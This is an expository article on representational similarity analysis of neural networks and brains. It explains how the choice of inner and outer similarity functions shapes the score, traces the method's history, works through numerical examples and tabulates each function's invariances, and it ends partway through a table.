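# Representational similarity analysis of neural networks: how the inner and outer similarity functions shape the result

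## Comparing two systems whose units do not correspond

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems respond internally to the same set of inputs. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, or a network and a region of the brain. RSA measures how alike the responses to each pair of inputs are within each system, then compares the two resulting tables, so it never has to compare the systems' activity directly. The method comes from neuroscience, and machine-learning researchers now use it too.

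Anyone who runs the analysis has to choose two functions, and the resulting score depends on both choices. The inner similarity function compares two inputs within one system, and its values fill that system's table. The outer similarity function compares the two systems' tables and returns the score.

### Why unit 17 has no counterpart

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. Each unit produces a number, its activation. Suppose a researcher trains two image classifiers of the same design, shows both the same photograph of a dog, and records the activations in one layer of each. Unit 17 in the first network need not correspond to unit 17 in the second, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary.

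The arithmetic of a layer makes this plain. What a hidden layer passes on for an input x is a sum over its units:

output(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and the offset that unit j applies to the input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and aⱼ holds the weights on the unit's outgoing connections. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, reordering the units does not change what the layer computes, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a short derivation of this property, called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits, and training from a random start does not favor any one of them.

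It may be possible to match the units of one network to those of another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet, a well-known early design, on ImageNet photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers then found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly over the validation images. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at around 0.3. In all five convolutional layers, some units had a near-perfect match and others did not.

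Forcing every unit into an exclusive pair often made the poor matches much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because two networks may use different numbers of units to cover the same features. If one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit.

More recent work gives more support to matching units. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that independent training runs often produce essentially the same set of features in a layer, differing mainly by a permutation. Matching still requires finding that permutation, though, and a permutation cannot match layers of different sizes, such as 512 and 2,048 units.

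The difficulty grows when one of the systems is a brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records signals from voxels, small volumes of tissue that each pool the activity of many neurons. A voxel has no natural counterpart among the units of a network or the voxels of another person's brain. In *Representational similarity analysis*, the paper that proposed the method, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) described this as a problem of defining the "correspondency" between the units of a model and the channels of a measurement. They noted that similar problems arise between recording techniques, subjects and species.

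One way to compare such systems is to estimate a mapping between them from data. A researcher can fit weights that predict each voxel from a network's units, or find the rotation that best aligns one network's activations with another's. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that such a mapping can be difficult to establish and generally requires a separate experimental data set. The researcher also has to decide in advance which mappings to allow, since a very flexible one can make quite different systems look alike.

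### Comparing relations among inputs

RSA compares how each system's responses to a shared set of inputs relate to one another, so the systems' units don't need to correspond. If system A responds to a dog and a wolf in nearly the same way and to a teapot quite differently, one can ask whether system B does too, whatever B consists of. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call the move from activity patterns to relations among them the "representational dissimilarity trick".

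A layer of two units is enough to show how representational similarity analysis compares networks whose units do not correspond. Suppose three inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1). A second network is identical except that its two units are swapped, so the same inputs produce (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 3). The networks look different when compared unit by unit, since their first units correlate at −0.33 across the three inputs. But the straight-line distances between the activation patterns are 2.24, 2.24 and 3.16 in both networks.

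RSA removes the need to match units between the two systems, but it requires an exact match between their inputs. Both systems must receive the same items, listed in the same order in both tables.

Let N be the number of inputs and D the number of units in the layer or channels in the recording. The representation is an N × D matrix R. Row Rᵢ is the activity pattern for input i, and column j holds the activations of unit j over all the inputs. The second system has a matrix R′ with rows for the same N inputs and D′ columns, where D′ need not equal D.

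The outputs of some layers must be reshaped to fit this form. A convolutional layer, common in image networks, applies the same filters at every position of an image, so its response to one input is a block of height × width × channels rather than a list. A researcher can flatten the block into one long row, or treat each position as its own row with only the channels as columns. The second option requires the two layers to have matching heights and widths.

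*Step one: fill a matrix for each system.* The inner similarity function s_in takes two rows of R and returns one number:

Sᵢⱼ = s_in(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

Doing this for all pairs gives an N by N table S, the representational similarity matrix (RSM). If the numbers measure dissimilarity, the table is called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), the usual form in neuroscience. Converting one into the other is often simple. For example, the popular correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation. The table's size does not depend on the number of units, so a layer of 512 units and a brain region of 3,000 voxels, each probed with 100 images, both yield a 100 by 100 table.

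*Step two: compare the matrices.* The distance from dog to wolf equals the distance from wolf to dog, so each pair of inputs appears twice in the table, once on either side of the diagonal. The analysis keeps one triangle, leaves out the diagonal, and writes the remaining entries as a list. That list is the vector v(S), with N(N−1)/2 entries. The outer similarity function s_out then compares the two lists:

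score = s_out(v(S), v(S′))

The names "inner" and "outer" follow a 2023 survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues. Neuroscientists often call the inner function a dissimilarity measure and the outer function an "RDM comparator", the term used in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*.

Subtracting one matrix from the other would assume that their values share a scale. Diedrichsen et al. (2020) explain that dissimilarity estimates typically lack units, so a model can predict only their ratios or order, not their actual values. A distance of 4 between two voxel patterns need not mean the same as a distance of 4 between two rows of network activations. Most outer functions therefore disregard overall scale. The matrices must still both contain similarities or both contain distances, because correlating similarities with distances would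 turn agreement into a negative score.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* applied the procedure to three kinds of measurement with no units in common: fMRI responses from several brain regions, electrical recordings from the scalp at successive moments, and the activations of layers in a convolutional network. Each yielded a 24 by 24 RDM for the same 24 object conditions, with 276 distinct pairs, and the researchers compared the RDMs by Spearman correlation.

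### Four basic functions

Four formulas cover most of the inner and outer similarity functions that RSA users choose. In each, a and b are lists of n numbers.

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences:

d(a, b) = √ Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as arrows from the origin. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they stand at right angles:

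cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting from each list its own mean, written ā and b̄. It equals 1 when a rising straight line relates the two lists exactly:

r(a, b) = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · √Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Spearman correlation replaces every number by its rank within its list, so that the smallest becomes 1, the next 2 and so on, with tied numbers sharing their average rank. It then takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks:

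ρ(a, b) = r(rank(a), rank(b))

It equals 1 whenever the two lists put their entries in the same order.

The same formula can serve as the inner or the outer similarity function, and readers can easily lose track of which use a paper is describing. In the inner function, a and b are the activity patterns for two inputs, and n is the number of units. In the outer function, a and b are the two systems' lists of pairwise similarities, and n is N(N−1)/2 for N inputs. An author who reports only having "used correlation" has described at most half of the analysis. The original 2008 paper used Pearson correlation for the inner function and Spearman correlation for the outer one.

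The diagonal is left out of the comparison because its zeros raise the correlation without being evidence that the two systems agree. Diagonal entries compare each input with itself, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes them as zero by definition in the basic type of RDM. For example, if two RDMs over four inputs have the six off-diagonal entries (2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 4, 4, 3, 3), in matching order, their Pearson correlation is exactly 0. Adding the four diagonal zeros to each list raises it to 0.81.

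*Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) made the same point with a simulation in which including the diagonal produced convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. According to the paper, researchers who measure the same condition repeatedly can estimate the diagonal entries instead of assuming them and use them to judge how reliable the patterns are, but they still have to leave these entries out of the comparison.

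### Four inputs, worked through

Suppose two systems each have a single unit and receive the same four inputs. The activations are 0, 1, 3 and 7 in system A, and 0, 1, 3 and 20 in system B. The systems differ only in how far the fourth input lies from the other three.

With one unit per system, every representation is a single column of four numbers, and each input is a point on a line. Euclidean distance, the inner function here, is then just the gap between two points. (Correlation distance would not work, since a pattern of one number has no variation to correlate.) Four inputs make 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs:

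| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 4 |

The second step uses the two distance columns as vectors, v(S) = (1, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4) for system A and v(S′) = (1, 3, 20, 2, 19, 17) for system B. We still need to choose an outer function to compare them.

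Spearman correlation uses only the two rank columns. They are identical, so the score is 1.000, the highest possible.

Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, which average 3.83 in A and 10.33 in B. With each system's mean subtracted, the products of the paired distances sum to 98.33, and the squares sum to 26.83 for A and 423.33 for B. The score is 98.33 / √(26.83 × 423.33) = 0.923.

Cosine similarity skips the subtraction and uses the raw distances. Their products sum to 336, and their squares sum to 115 for one system and 1,064 for the other, so the cosine similarity is 336 / √(115 × 1,064) = 0.961.

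With the same inputs, activations and inner function, the three outer functions give similarities of 1.000, 0.923 and 0.961 between the representations of A and B. The first value indicates a perfect match, while the other two indicate differences of different sizes. There is no true value to check them against. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) call the lack of a general ground truth a crucial problem in the field. For *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 measures of representational similarity, they had to construct sets of models for which they could argue what the right answer should be.

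## From psychology to brain research to machine learning

The idea behind RSA came from psychology, where it began as an answer to an old question about what makes someone's mental state represent a square when they look at one. A traditional answer, going back to Aristotle, is that the mental state resembles the object. Taken literally, this would require something square inside the head.

In 1970, the American psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among internal representations resemble the relations among the objects they represent. The internal state for a square need not be square, they wrote, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this match in structure between two sets of relations "second-order isomorphism".

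Shepard and Chipman's experiment already had the basic structure of an RSA. People judged how similar the shapes of 15 US states were, comparing all 105 pairs once with only the names and once with the outlines. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, so the remembered shapes related to each other much as the visible shapes did. Shepard and Chipman could establish this without knowing what a remembered shape consists of.

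Shimon Edelman, a cognitive scientist, built a theory of vision on the same idea in 1998. He proposed that the visual system represents a shape by its similarity to a small number of reference shapes. Each reference shape has its own detector, which responds more weakly the more the viewed shape differs from that reference shape. Together, the detectors' responses give the viewed shape a position in an internal space. The theory requires only that distances in that space reflect the differences among shapes in the world.

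Edelman also graded how faithful such a representation can be. At the lowest grade, different objects get different representations. This allows an animal to tell them apart but gives it no basis for treating a new object like a familiar one. A better representation also preserves each object's nearest neighbor, so that something more like a cat than a dog is represented closer to the cat than to the dog. At the highest grade, the representation preserves the whole rank order of distances between objects.

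Psychologists had known since the 1960s that the rank order of dissimilarities contains a lot of information. Shepard and the statistician Joseph Kruskal had developed multidimensional scaling, a technique that places items on a map so that the distances between them reflect their dissimilarities. Their versions needed only the order of the dissimilarities, and with enough items that order nearly fixes the arrangement, apart from its overall size and orientation. Four items are too few, as systems A and B in the worked example show, but with many items in a space of few dimensions, two arrangements that share an order can differ much less.

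### Two networks in place of a mind and the world

Second-order isomorphism originally related a mind to the world outside it. Philosophers had a reason to extend it to comparisons between two minds or two networks. Paul Churchland had suggested that a concept is a position in the space of a brain's possible activity patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two brains do not have the same neurons, so their spaces do not have the same axes, and a position in one cannot be identified with a position in the other. The same problem arises with neural networks, because unit 17 in one network need not correspond to unit 17 in another.

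In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compared small networks trained to sort colors into categories. The networks differed in their input encoding and number of hidden units. For each network, they measured the distances between the hidden activations for all pairs of inputs, then correlated these distances across networks. Networks trained on the same task arrived at similar arrangements of hidden activations despite their different encodings and sizes. Laakso and Cottrell developed the method further in a 2000 journal article.

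In current terms, the inner function was a distance and the outer function was a correlation. Researchers therefore first used the method on artificial networks about ten years before it got its name, to settle what it could mean for two systems to share a concept. Measuring the correlation is easier than determining whether a high value establishes shared content. The measurement does, however, answer the narrower objection that spaces with different axes cannot be compared.

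### The founding paper and its three branches

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini named the method in 2008. *Representational similarity analysis* aimed to connect three branches of neuroscience that had trouble exchanging results: measurements of brain activity, measurements of behavior, and computational models. A model of vision produces activations, a scanner produces voxel signals, and a behavioral experiment may produce only reaction times, but each can be converted into a table of dissimilarities between the same stimuli.

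The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, where Kriegeskorte continued this work, describes the dissimilarity matrix as a hub. Once researchers have a matrix for a brain region, they can use the same method to compare it with one from another region, another person, another species or a model. They can also build matrices from behavior, by asking people to rate how different two pictures look or by counting how often people mistake one for the other.

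The demonstration in the founding paper used fMRI recordings of responses to pictures of objects. The researchers studied early visual cortex, where the cortex begins processing visual input, and the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. They related both regions to computational models ranging from simple to complex.

The paper's inner function, correlation distance, ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, through 1 for uncorrelated ones, to 2 for exact opposites. It ignores the overall strength of a response, so two stimuli can count as similar even if one evokes a much stronger response in the region than the other. The outer function, Spearman correlation, does not require a linear relationship between a model's dissimilarities and a brain region's.

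They also used multidimensional scaling twice. The first map placed stimuli according to how similarly a region responded to them. The second showed brain regions and models together, with each point representing an entire matrix and the distance between two points showing how much their matrices differed. The outer function therefore determined the layout of the whole second map, in addition to scoring single pairs of systems.

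### Monkeys, humans and 92 pictures

A month later, in December 2008, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues) showed what the method could do by testing whether humans and monkeys represent objects alike. Inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a late stage of the visual pathway and plays a large part in recognizing objects.

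Monkeys and humans saw the same 92 photographs of isolated objects, among them faces, bodies, animals, fruit and tools, but almost everything else about the two experiments differed. In two monkeys, the experimenters used electrodes to record from 674 neurons, one at a time. The monkeys saw each picture for 105 milliseconds with no pause before the next, and a neuron's response was its average firing rate in a 140-millisecond window. Four human volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner and saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, with several seconds between pictures. The analysis used 316 voxels per person, chosen in separate scanning runs for their strong response to the pictures.

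The researchers pointed out that neurons cannot be matched exactly even within a species, because two individuals have different numbers of them. They computed correlation distances within each animal or person, averaged the human matrices over subjects and sessions, and ended with one 92 by 92 matrix per species.

Across the 4,186 pairs of pictures, the human and monkey dissimilarities had a Pearson correlation of 0.49, although the colored matrices printed in the article show ranks, as percentiles within each species. The founding paper, from the same laboratory weeks earlier, had used Spearman correlation as the outer function, so there was no settled pair of functions even at the beginning.

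To test whether the correlation of 0.49 could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the picture labels of one matrix 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. The shuffling matters because the 4,186 pairs are far from independent. Each picture takes part in 91 of them, so a single odd response pattern alters 91 entries, which a standard significance test would treat as separate pieces of evidence. The observed correlation was significant at p < 0.0001.

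In both species, the largest division was between animate and inanimate objects, and among the animate objects, faces and bodies formed separate groups. A clustering program found these categories by repeatedly merging the most similar groups of responses, without being given the categories in advance.

A match between two big clusters could produce a sizable correlation by itself, so the researchers also computed the correlation within subsets of the pictures:

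| Pairs included | Human–monkey correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both showing humans | 0.66 |
| Both showing nonhuman animals | 0.35 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

The agreement persists within both the animate and the inanimate pictures, so it does not come only from the division between them, but it is quite uneven. The pictures of humans include both faces and bodies, and that difference probably explains part of the 0.66 figure. Among human faces alone there was no detectable agreement, though with only 12 pictures and 66 pairs, that test had little power. The researchers suggested another possible reason, that each species represents the faces of its own kind in a special way.

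They also asked which pictures the two species represented differently. For each picture, they correlated its 91 dissimilarities in humans with its 91 dissimilarities in monkeys, and about two-thirds of the pictures showed significant agreement. Agreement was weakest for an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that the volunteers had described as ambiguous. This is good evidence that the matrices carry information about how people interpret a picture, beyond the noise and the large clusters.

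The study offers one comparison for judging the correlation of 0.49 between species. Human IT correlated at 0.38 with human early visual cortex, whose responses showed almost no grouping by category. Two regions can therefore differ in their most obvious structure and still have a correlation not far below 0.49. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that both regions reflect visual similarity, such as shared shape, but only IT adds the strong division by category. The two correlations also involve different amounts of measurement noise, so the difference between them should not be interpreted too precisely.

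The article tested simple descriptions of the images, such as silhouettes and color histograms, along with a model of the first visual area and one version of HMAX, a well-known brain-inspired model of object recognition. None of them grouped the pictures into the categories found in IT, so reproducing those categories became a clear target for modelers.

### Deep networks as models of the brain

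Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with the same target. They used 96 pictures and had both human fMRI data and monkey recordings for 92 of them. The models included HMAX and other neuroscience models, several standard feature sets from computer vision, and the layers of AlexNet, which was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs.

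They explained why they chose RSA over predicting brain activity directly. The representations had between 99 and 2,904,000 units. A linear map from the largest to a region of 316 voxels would have about 918 million weights, and fitting it would require strong assumptions and much more brain data. RSA needs no such map, so they could test an already trained network on one modest set of pictures.

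The outer function was Kendall's tau-a. Like Spearman correlation, it uses only the order of the dissimilarities. It counts the pairs of dissimilarities that the two matrices put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. Kriegeskorte (2015, *Advanced topics talk*) recommended it for comparisons that include categorical models, which predict many tied values, because other correlation coefficients can rank such a model above the true one.

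The researchers also estimated a noise ceiling, the score a perfect model would be expected to get given the noise in the recordings. They could do this only for the human data, because two monkeys were too few. Most of the older models had small but significant correlations with IT, and none reached the ceiling. The older models often grouped human faces, which look alike, but unlike IT, they did not place human and animal faces in a single cluster.

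AlexNet did better, and its later layers did better than its early ones. Layers 6 and 7 came close to the ceiling. The researchers then trained three linear classifiers on features from layer 7 to separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. Together, the three classifiers' outputs reached the ceiling. A weighted combination of the classifiers and the network's layers fitted human IT better still, when tested on pictures that the researchers had not used to set the weights.

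This result did much to make deep networks serious candidates as models of the visual brain. A network trained only to label photographs had matched IT more closely than models designed with the brain in mind. The claim in the title is less secure, because AlexNet differed from the unsupervised models in depth and amount of training data as well as in having labels, and the other supervised models in the comparison had learned from only 884 images. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Fully fitting human IT also required adding category divisions that the plain network had represented too weakly.

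### Networks compared with networks

In the 2014 study, one side of the comparison was always a brain. By 2019, several groups were using RSA for comparisons in which both sides were artificial or one side was not a network.

Dwivedi and Roig (2019) used RSA to help choose which trained network to adapt to a new task. Engineers often adapt networks this way when they have little data for the new task, but trying every available network takes a lot of computation. Dwivedi and Roig computed RSA scores between networks trained on different visual tasks, such as estimating depth or labeling the parts of a scene, which required a few images and no further training. Networks with higher scores tended to transfer better. For one scene-labeling data set, the best starting network was, surprisingly, one trained on a different task, and the RSA scores helped identify strong candidates. They kept the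 inner and outer functions of the founding paper.

Abnar and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language. They compared the layers of several language models with one another and with brain recordings from people reading a story. They also introduced representational stability analysis, a variant in which both matrices come from the same model under two settings. Correlating the matrices from a model given more or less of the preceding text shows how much its representation of a sentence depends on context. The units already match in this case, so RSA serves as a convenient summary of how far the relations among sentences have shifted.

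Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) compared a network with syntax trees rather than with another network. They wanted to know whether the network's activations for a sentence reflect how its words group into phrases, which a syntax tree shows as a branching diagram. Pearson correlation and Euclidean distance require lists of numbers, so they don't apply to trees. Chrupała and Alishahi used a tree kernel, which scores two trees by the fragments they have in common, and compared the resulting matrix with one computed from activations. They checked the procedure on a small artificial language of arithmetic expressions, where they knew the right structure, before turning to English.

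Their study shows that the two-step design had always allowed a different inner function for each system, provided that each function suits its system's material. The score then depends on three choices, and a low value may come from a poor kernel as easily as from a network that does not encode syntax.

### The usual pair

Correlation distance for the inner function and Spearman correlation for the outer one became the most familiar combination in work that relates networks to brains. *Reconstructing feedback representations in the ventral visual pathway*, a typical example, uses them to compare the layers of an image-generating network with early visual cortex and IT, over the 12,090 pairs formed by 156 pictures.

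Teaching material helped establish the habit of comparing dissimilarity matrices by rank correlation. *MVPA 8*, a set of lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives rank correlation as the default, with Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients as the two options. The reason given is that treating a dissimilarity of 4 as twice a dissimilarity of 2 requires assuming that features add up linearly in the measured patterns and that the fMRI signal grows in proportion to neural activity. If these assumptions fail, subtracting the mean does not correct the problem.

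Many methodologists in neuroscience have meanwhile moved from the original inner function to Euclidean distances, often adjusted for noise that voxels share and cross-validated so that noise does not inflate them. For the outer function, newer alternatives allow for the dependence among entries of a matrix. A paper that cites the 2008 article for its choice of functions therefore follows the original convention, which specialists in the method no longer generally recommend.

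### What changed when the brain dropped out

Much of the original reasoning concerned the difficulty of measuring brains, and a comparison between two networks removes most of that difficulty.

Noise is the clearest case, because a scanner records two different patterns when a person sees the same picture twice. A trained network run in its normal test mode returns the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences. Kriegeskorte had recommended rank correlation for cases in which measurement errors might distort a linear relation between matrices, and the argument in the NIMH slides rested on how an fMRI signal arises. Neither argument applies to activations read from a computer's memory. A researcher may still prefer rank correlation for comparing two networks, for instance because one stretches large distances more than the other and this difference seems unimportant.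 But that is a decision about what should count as similar, and the researcher has to justify it separately.

The case for Kendall's tau-a also weakens. Tau-a has an advantage when a model predicts ties, as a purely categorical model does by giving every within-category pair the same value. But distances between continuous activations almost never tie exactly, and without ties tau-a equals tau-b, the version that adjusts for them.

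Neuroscientists also worried about sampling. The 674 neurons in the monkey study, for example, were a tiny fraction of those in IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte noted that the analysis therefore has to assume that the measured responses preserve the geometry of the full neural population. They added that this would hold to high precision if the measurements sampled the population's dimensions at random. Researchers studying an artificial network do not need this assumption, because they can record every unit in the layer.

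The number of stimuli was also small because brain data take a long time to collect. The human half of the 2008 comparison took nearly seven and a half hours of fMRI recording for 92 pictures, and the researchers acknowledged that using so many conditions made each response estimate noisier than fewer would have. A network can process 10,000 pictures in minutes, which gives 49,995,000 pairs. At that scale, matrix size becomes the practical limit, and a researcher has to choose which pictures to include instead of using as many as scanner time allows.

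Plentiful inputs weaken one of the arguments for using RSA. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte avoided fitting a map between units and voxels largely because they had too little data to fit it. A researcher comparing two networks can easily collect enough data to learn a linear map on one set of inputs and test it on another. RSA still works when one side is a syntax tree or a table of human judgments, but it is one of several options for comparing the activations of two layers.

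Some older practices apply unchanged to neural networks. Shuffling the input labels is still necessary, because each input contributes to many pairs, which makes the matrix entries dependent on one another even without noise. The choice of pictures also matters, because a set divided evenly between animals and tools can produce a correlation driven by that one division, whether the responses come from cortex or from a layer of AlexNet.

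## The inner similarity function

The outer function works only on the finished matrices, so a difference between activity patterns that the inner similarity function discards cannot affect the final score. *THINGSvision* (Muttenthaler and Hebart, 2021) describes a toolbox for extracting network activations in which the user can easily switch between Euclidean distance, correlation distance, cosine distance and a Gaussian kernel. These options define similarity differently, so which of two inputs lies closer to a third can depend on the one chosen.

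### A change of nearest neighbor

Suppose a layer of two units produces the patterns a = (1, 0), b = (5, 0) and c = (0, 1) for three inputs.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 4 |
| a and c | 0 | 1.41 |
| b and c | 0 | 5.10 |

Pattern b is the nearest neighbor of a under cosine similarity, because the two point in the same direction, but c is nearer under Euclidean distance, because b is much stronger than a.

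Both answers are valid. Suppose the two units hold a classifier's final scores for "dog" and "cat", and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The classifier then gives "dog" a probability of 73% for input a, 99% for b and 27% for c. Cosine similarity groups a with b, which get the same label with different confidence, while Euclidean distance groups a with c, which get opposite labels, both with low confidence. A researcher studying categories would probably want the cosine grouping, while one studying confidence might prefer the Euclidean one.

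*Measures of Neural Similarity* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same kind of reversal for brain data, with Pearson correlation in place of cosine. Its example uses two voxels. Subtracting the mean from two values always leaves two opposite numbers, so the correlation is either 1 or −1, which is more extreme than usual. The reversal still occurs with a third unit that stays at zero. The correlations are then 1 for a and b and −0.5 for a and c, and the Euclidean distances remain 4 and 1.41.

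### What each formula measures

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two activation patterns, so it depends on both which units respond and how strongly. *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area*, an fMRI study, uses Euclidean distance because correlation distance captures only the spatial pattern.

Units whose activations vary most across inputs have the most influence on Euclidean distance. Averaged over all pairs of inputs, a unit's contribution to the squared distance is twice its variance. A unit with a standard deviation of 10 therefore contributes 100 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1.

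Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two activity patterns divided by the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths removes each pattern's overall strength, so only the proportions of activity across units matter. The distance depends on where zero lies, because it is based on the angle between the two patterns, drawn as vectors from the origin.

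Correlation distance also subtracts each pattern's mean. It therefore ignores both the average level and the strength of a response, and measures whether the units that respond above average to one input also do so to the other.

*Insular intracranial activity identifies multiple facial expressions via diverse, intermixed temporal patterns* (2026) analyzed short electrical responses, in which a pattern consists of successive moments instead of units. In its toy example, single waves differed in several ways, including amplitude. Euclidean distance captured all the differences, but Pearson and Spearman correlation missed the changes in amplitude.

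Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the units vary together:

d_M(a, b) = √((a − b) Σ⁻¹ (a − b)ᵀ)

Here a and b are rows of D numbers, one per unit, and Σ is a D × D covariance matrix, not a sum. In neuroscience, Σ usually describes measurement noise, and Nili and colleagues explain the Mahalanobis distance as the Euclidean distance after a linear recoding that whitens the noise, giving it equal variance in every direction. Suppose the noise in two voxels has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a Euclidean length of 1.41, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 1.03 and 4.47. Noise often raises both voxels together, so a joint rise is weak evidence that two inputs evoke different responses. Mahalanobis distance thus measures how easily two inputs can be told apart despite the noise. Neuroscientists often cross-validate it.

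A trained network in its normal test mode has no such noise, so a Mahalanobis distance requires another covariance matrix. The obvious choice is the covariance of the units over the inputs. The distance then measures how large a difference is relative to the variation across the input set, rather than relative to noise.

Kernels are similarity functions that act as dot products, possibly after a nonlinear transformation of the patterns. The linear kernel is the plain dot product, Σaᵢbᵢ, which measures shared activity weighted by strength. A pattern therefore need not be its own closest match. In the example above, the linear kernel gives a value of 5 for a with b but only 1 for a with itself.

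The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function kernel, is exp(−d(a, b)² / (2σ²)), where d is the Euclidean distance and σ is a width the analyst sets. It measures whether two inputs are close neighbors on that scale. With σ = 1, the value is 0.37 for a and c and below 0.001 for both pairs that include b, so the matrix barely shows that b is farther from c than from a. With σ = 10, the values are 0.99 for a and c, 0.92 for a and b, and 0.88 for b and c. When σ is large relative to the distances, the kernel is close to 1 − d² / (2σ²), so it carries the same information as squared Euclidean distance.

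### Which changes leave the values alone

An inner similarity function's invariances follow from its formula. Rotating or reflecting the activation space multiplies every pattern by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity. This leaves the dot product of any two patterns a and b unchanged: (aQ)(bQ)ᵀ = aQQᵀbᵀ = abᵀ. Cosine similarity and the linear kernel depend only on dot products, as does Euclidean distance, since d(a, b)² = a·a + b·b − 2a·b. The Gaussian kernel depends only on Euclidean distance. Rotations and reflections therefore change none of these functions.

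A shift adds the same pattern t to the response to every input. Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian kernel depend only on differences between patterns, so a shift does not affect them, because (a + t) − (b + t) = a − b. A shift can change cosine similarity and the linear kernel, which depend on where the patterns lie relative to the origin.

Applying any invertible linear map A to the units also leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged, if the analyst re-estimates the covariance afterward. The difference a − b becomes (a − b)A and the covariance Σ becomes AᵀΣA, so the squared distance is (a − b)A(AᵀΣA)⁻¹Aᵀ(a − b)ᵀ. The maps cancel, leaving (a − b)Σ⁻¹(a − b)ᵀ.

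Only some rotations and shifts preserve correlation. Correlation subtracts each pattern's mean, which removes the part of the pattern that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), in which all units are equally active. A rotation therefore preserves correlation in general only if it keeps that direction in place or exactly reverses it. Reordering the units keeps it in place, but most rotations do neither. A shift has no effect if it adds the same number to every unit, but otherwise part of it remains after the subtraction.

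| Change to the activations | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation | Mahalanobis | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Rotate or reflect the space | same | same | changes | same | same | same |
| Multiply all patterns by one positive number | rescaled | same | same | same | rescaled | changes |
| Multiply each pattern by its own positive number | changes | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
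| Add one number to all units for all inputs | same | changes | same | same | changes | same |
| Add one arbitrary pattern to every pattern | same | changes | changes | same | changes | same |
| Add to each pattern its own constant across units | changes | changes | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Multiply each unit by its own positive number | changes | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |
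| Apply any invertible linear map to the units | changes | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |

Rescaling the matrix multiplies every entry by the same positive factor. This does not change the final score if the outer function is insensitive to scale, as Pearson, Spearman and cosine are. With a Gaussian kernel, a rank correlation is also unaffected by scaling all distances equally, because the kernel always decreases with distance and so its values keep the same order.

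Correlation's dependence on the axes shows up with three units and two patterns:

| Version | Patterns | Pearson | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | −0.50 | 0 | 1.41 |
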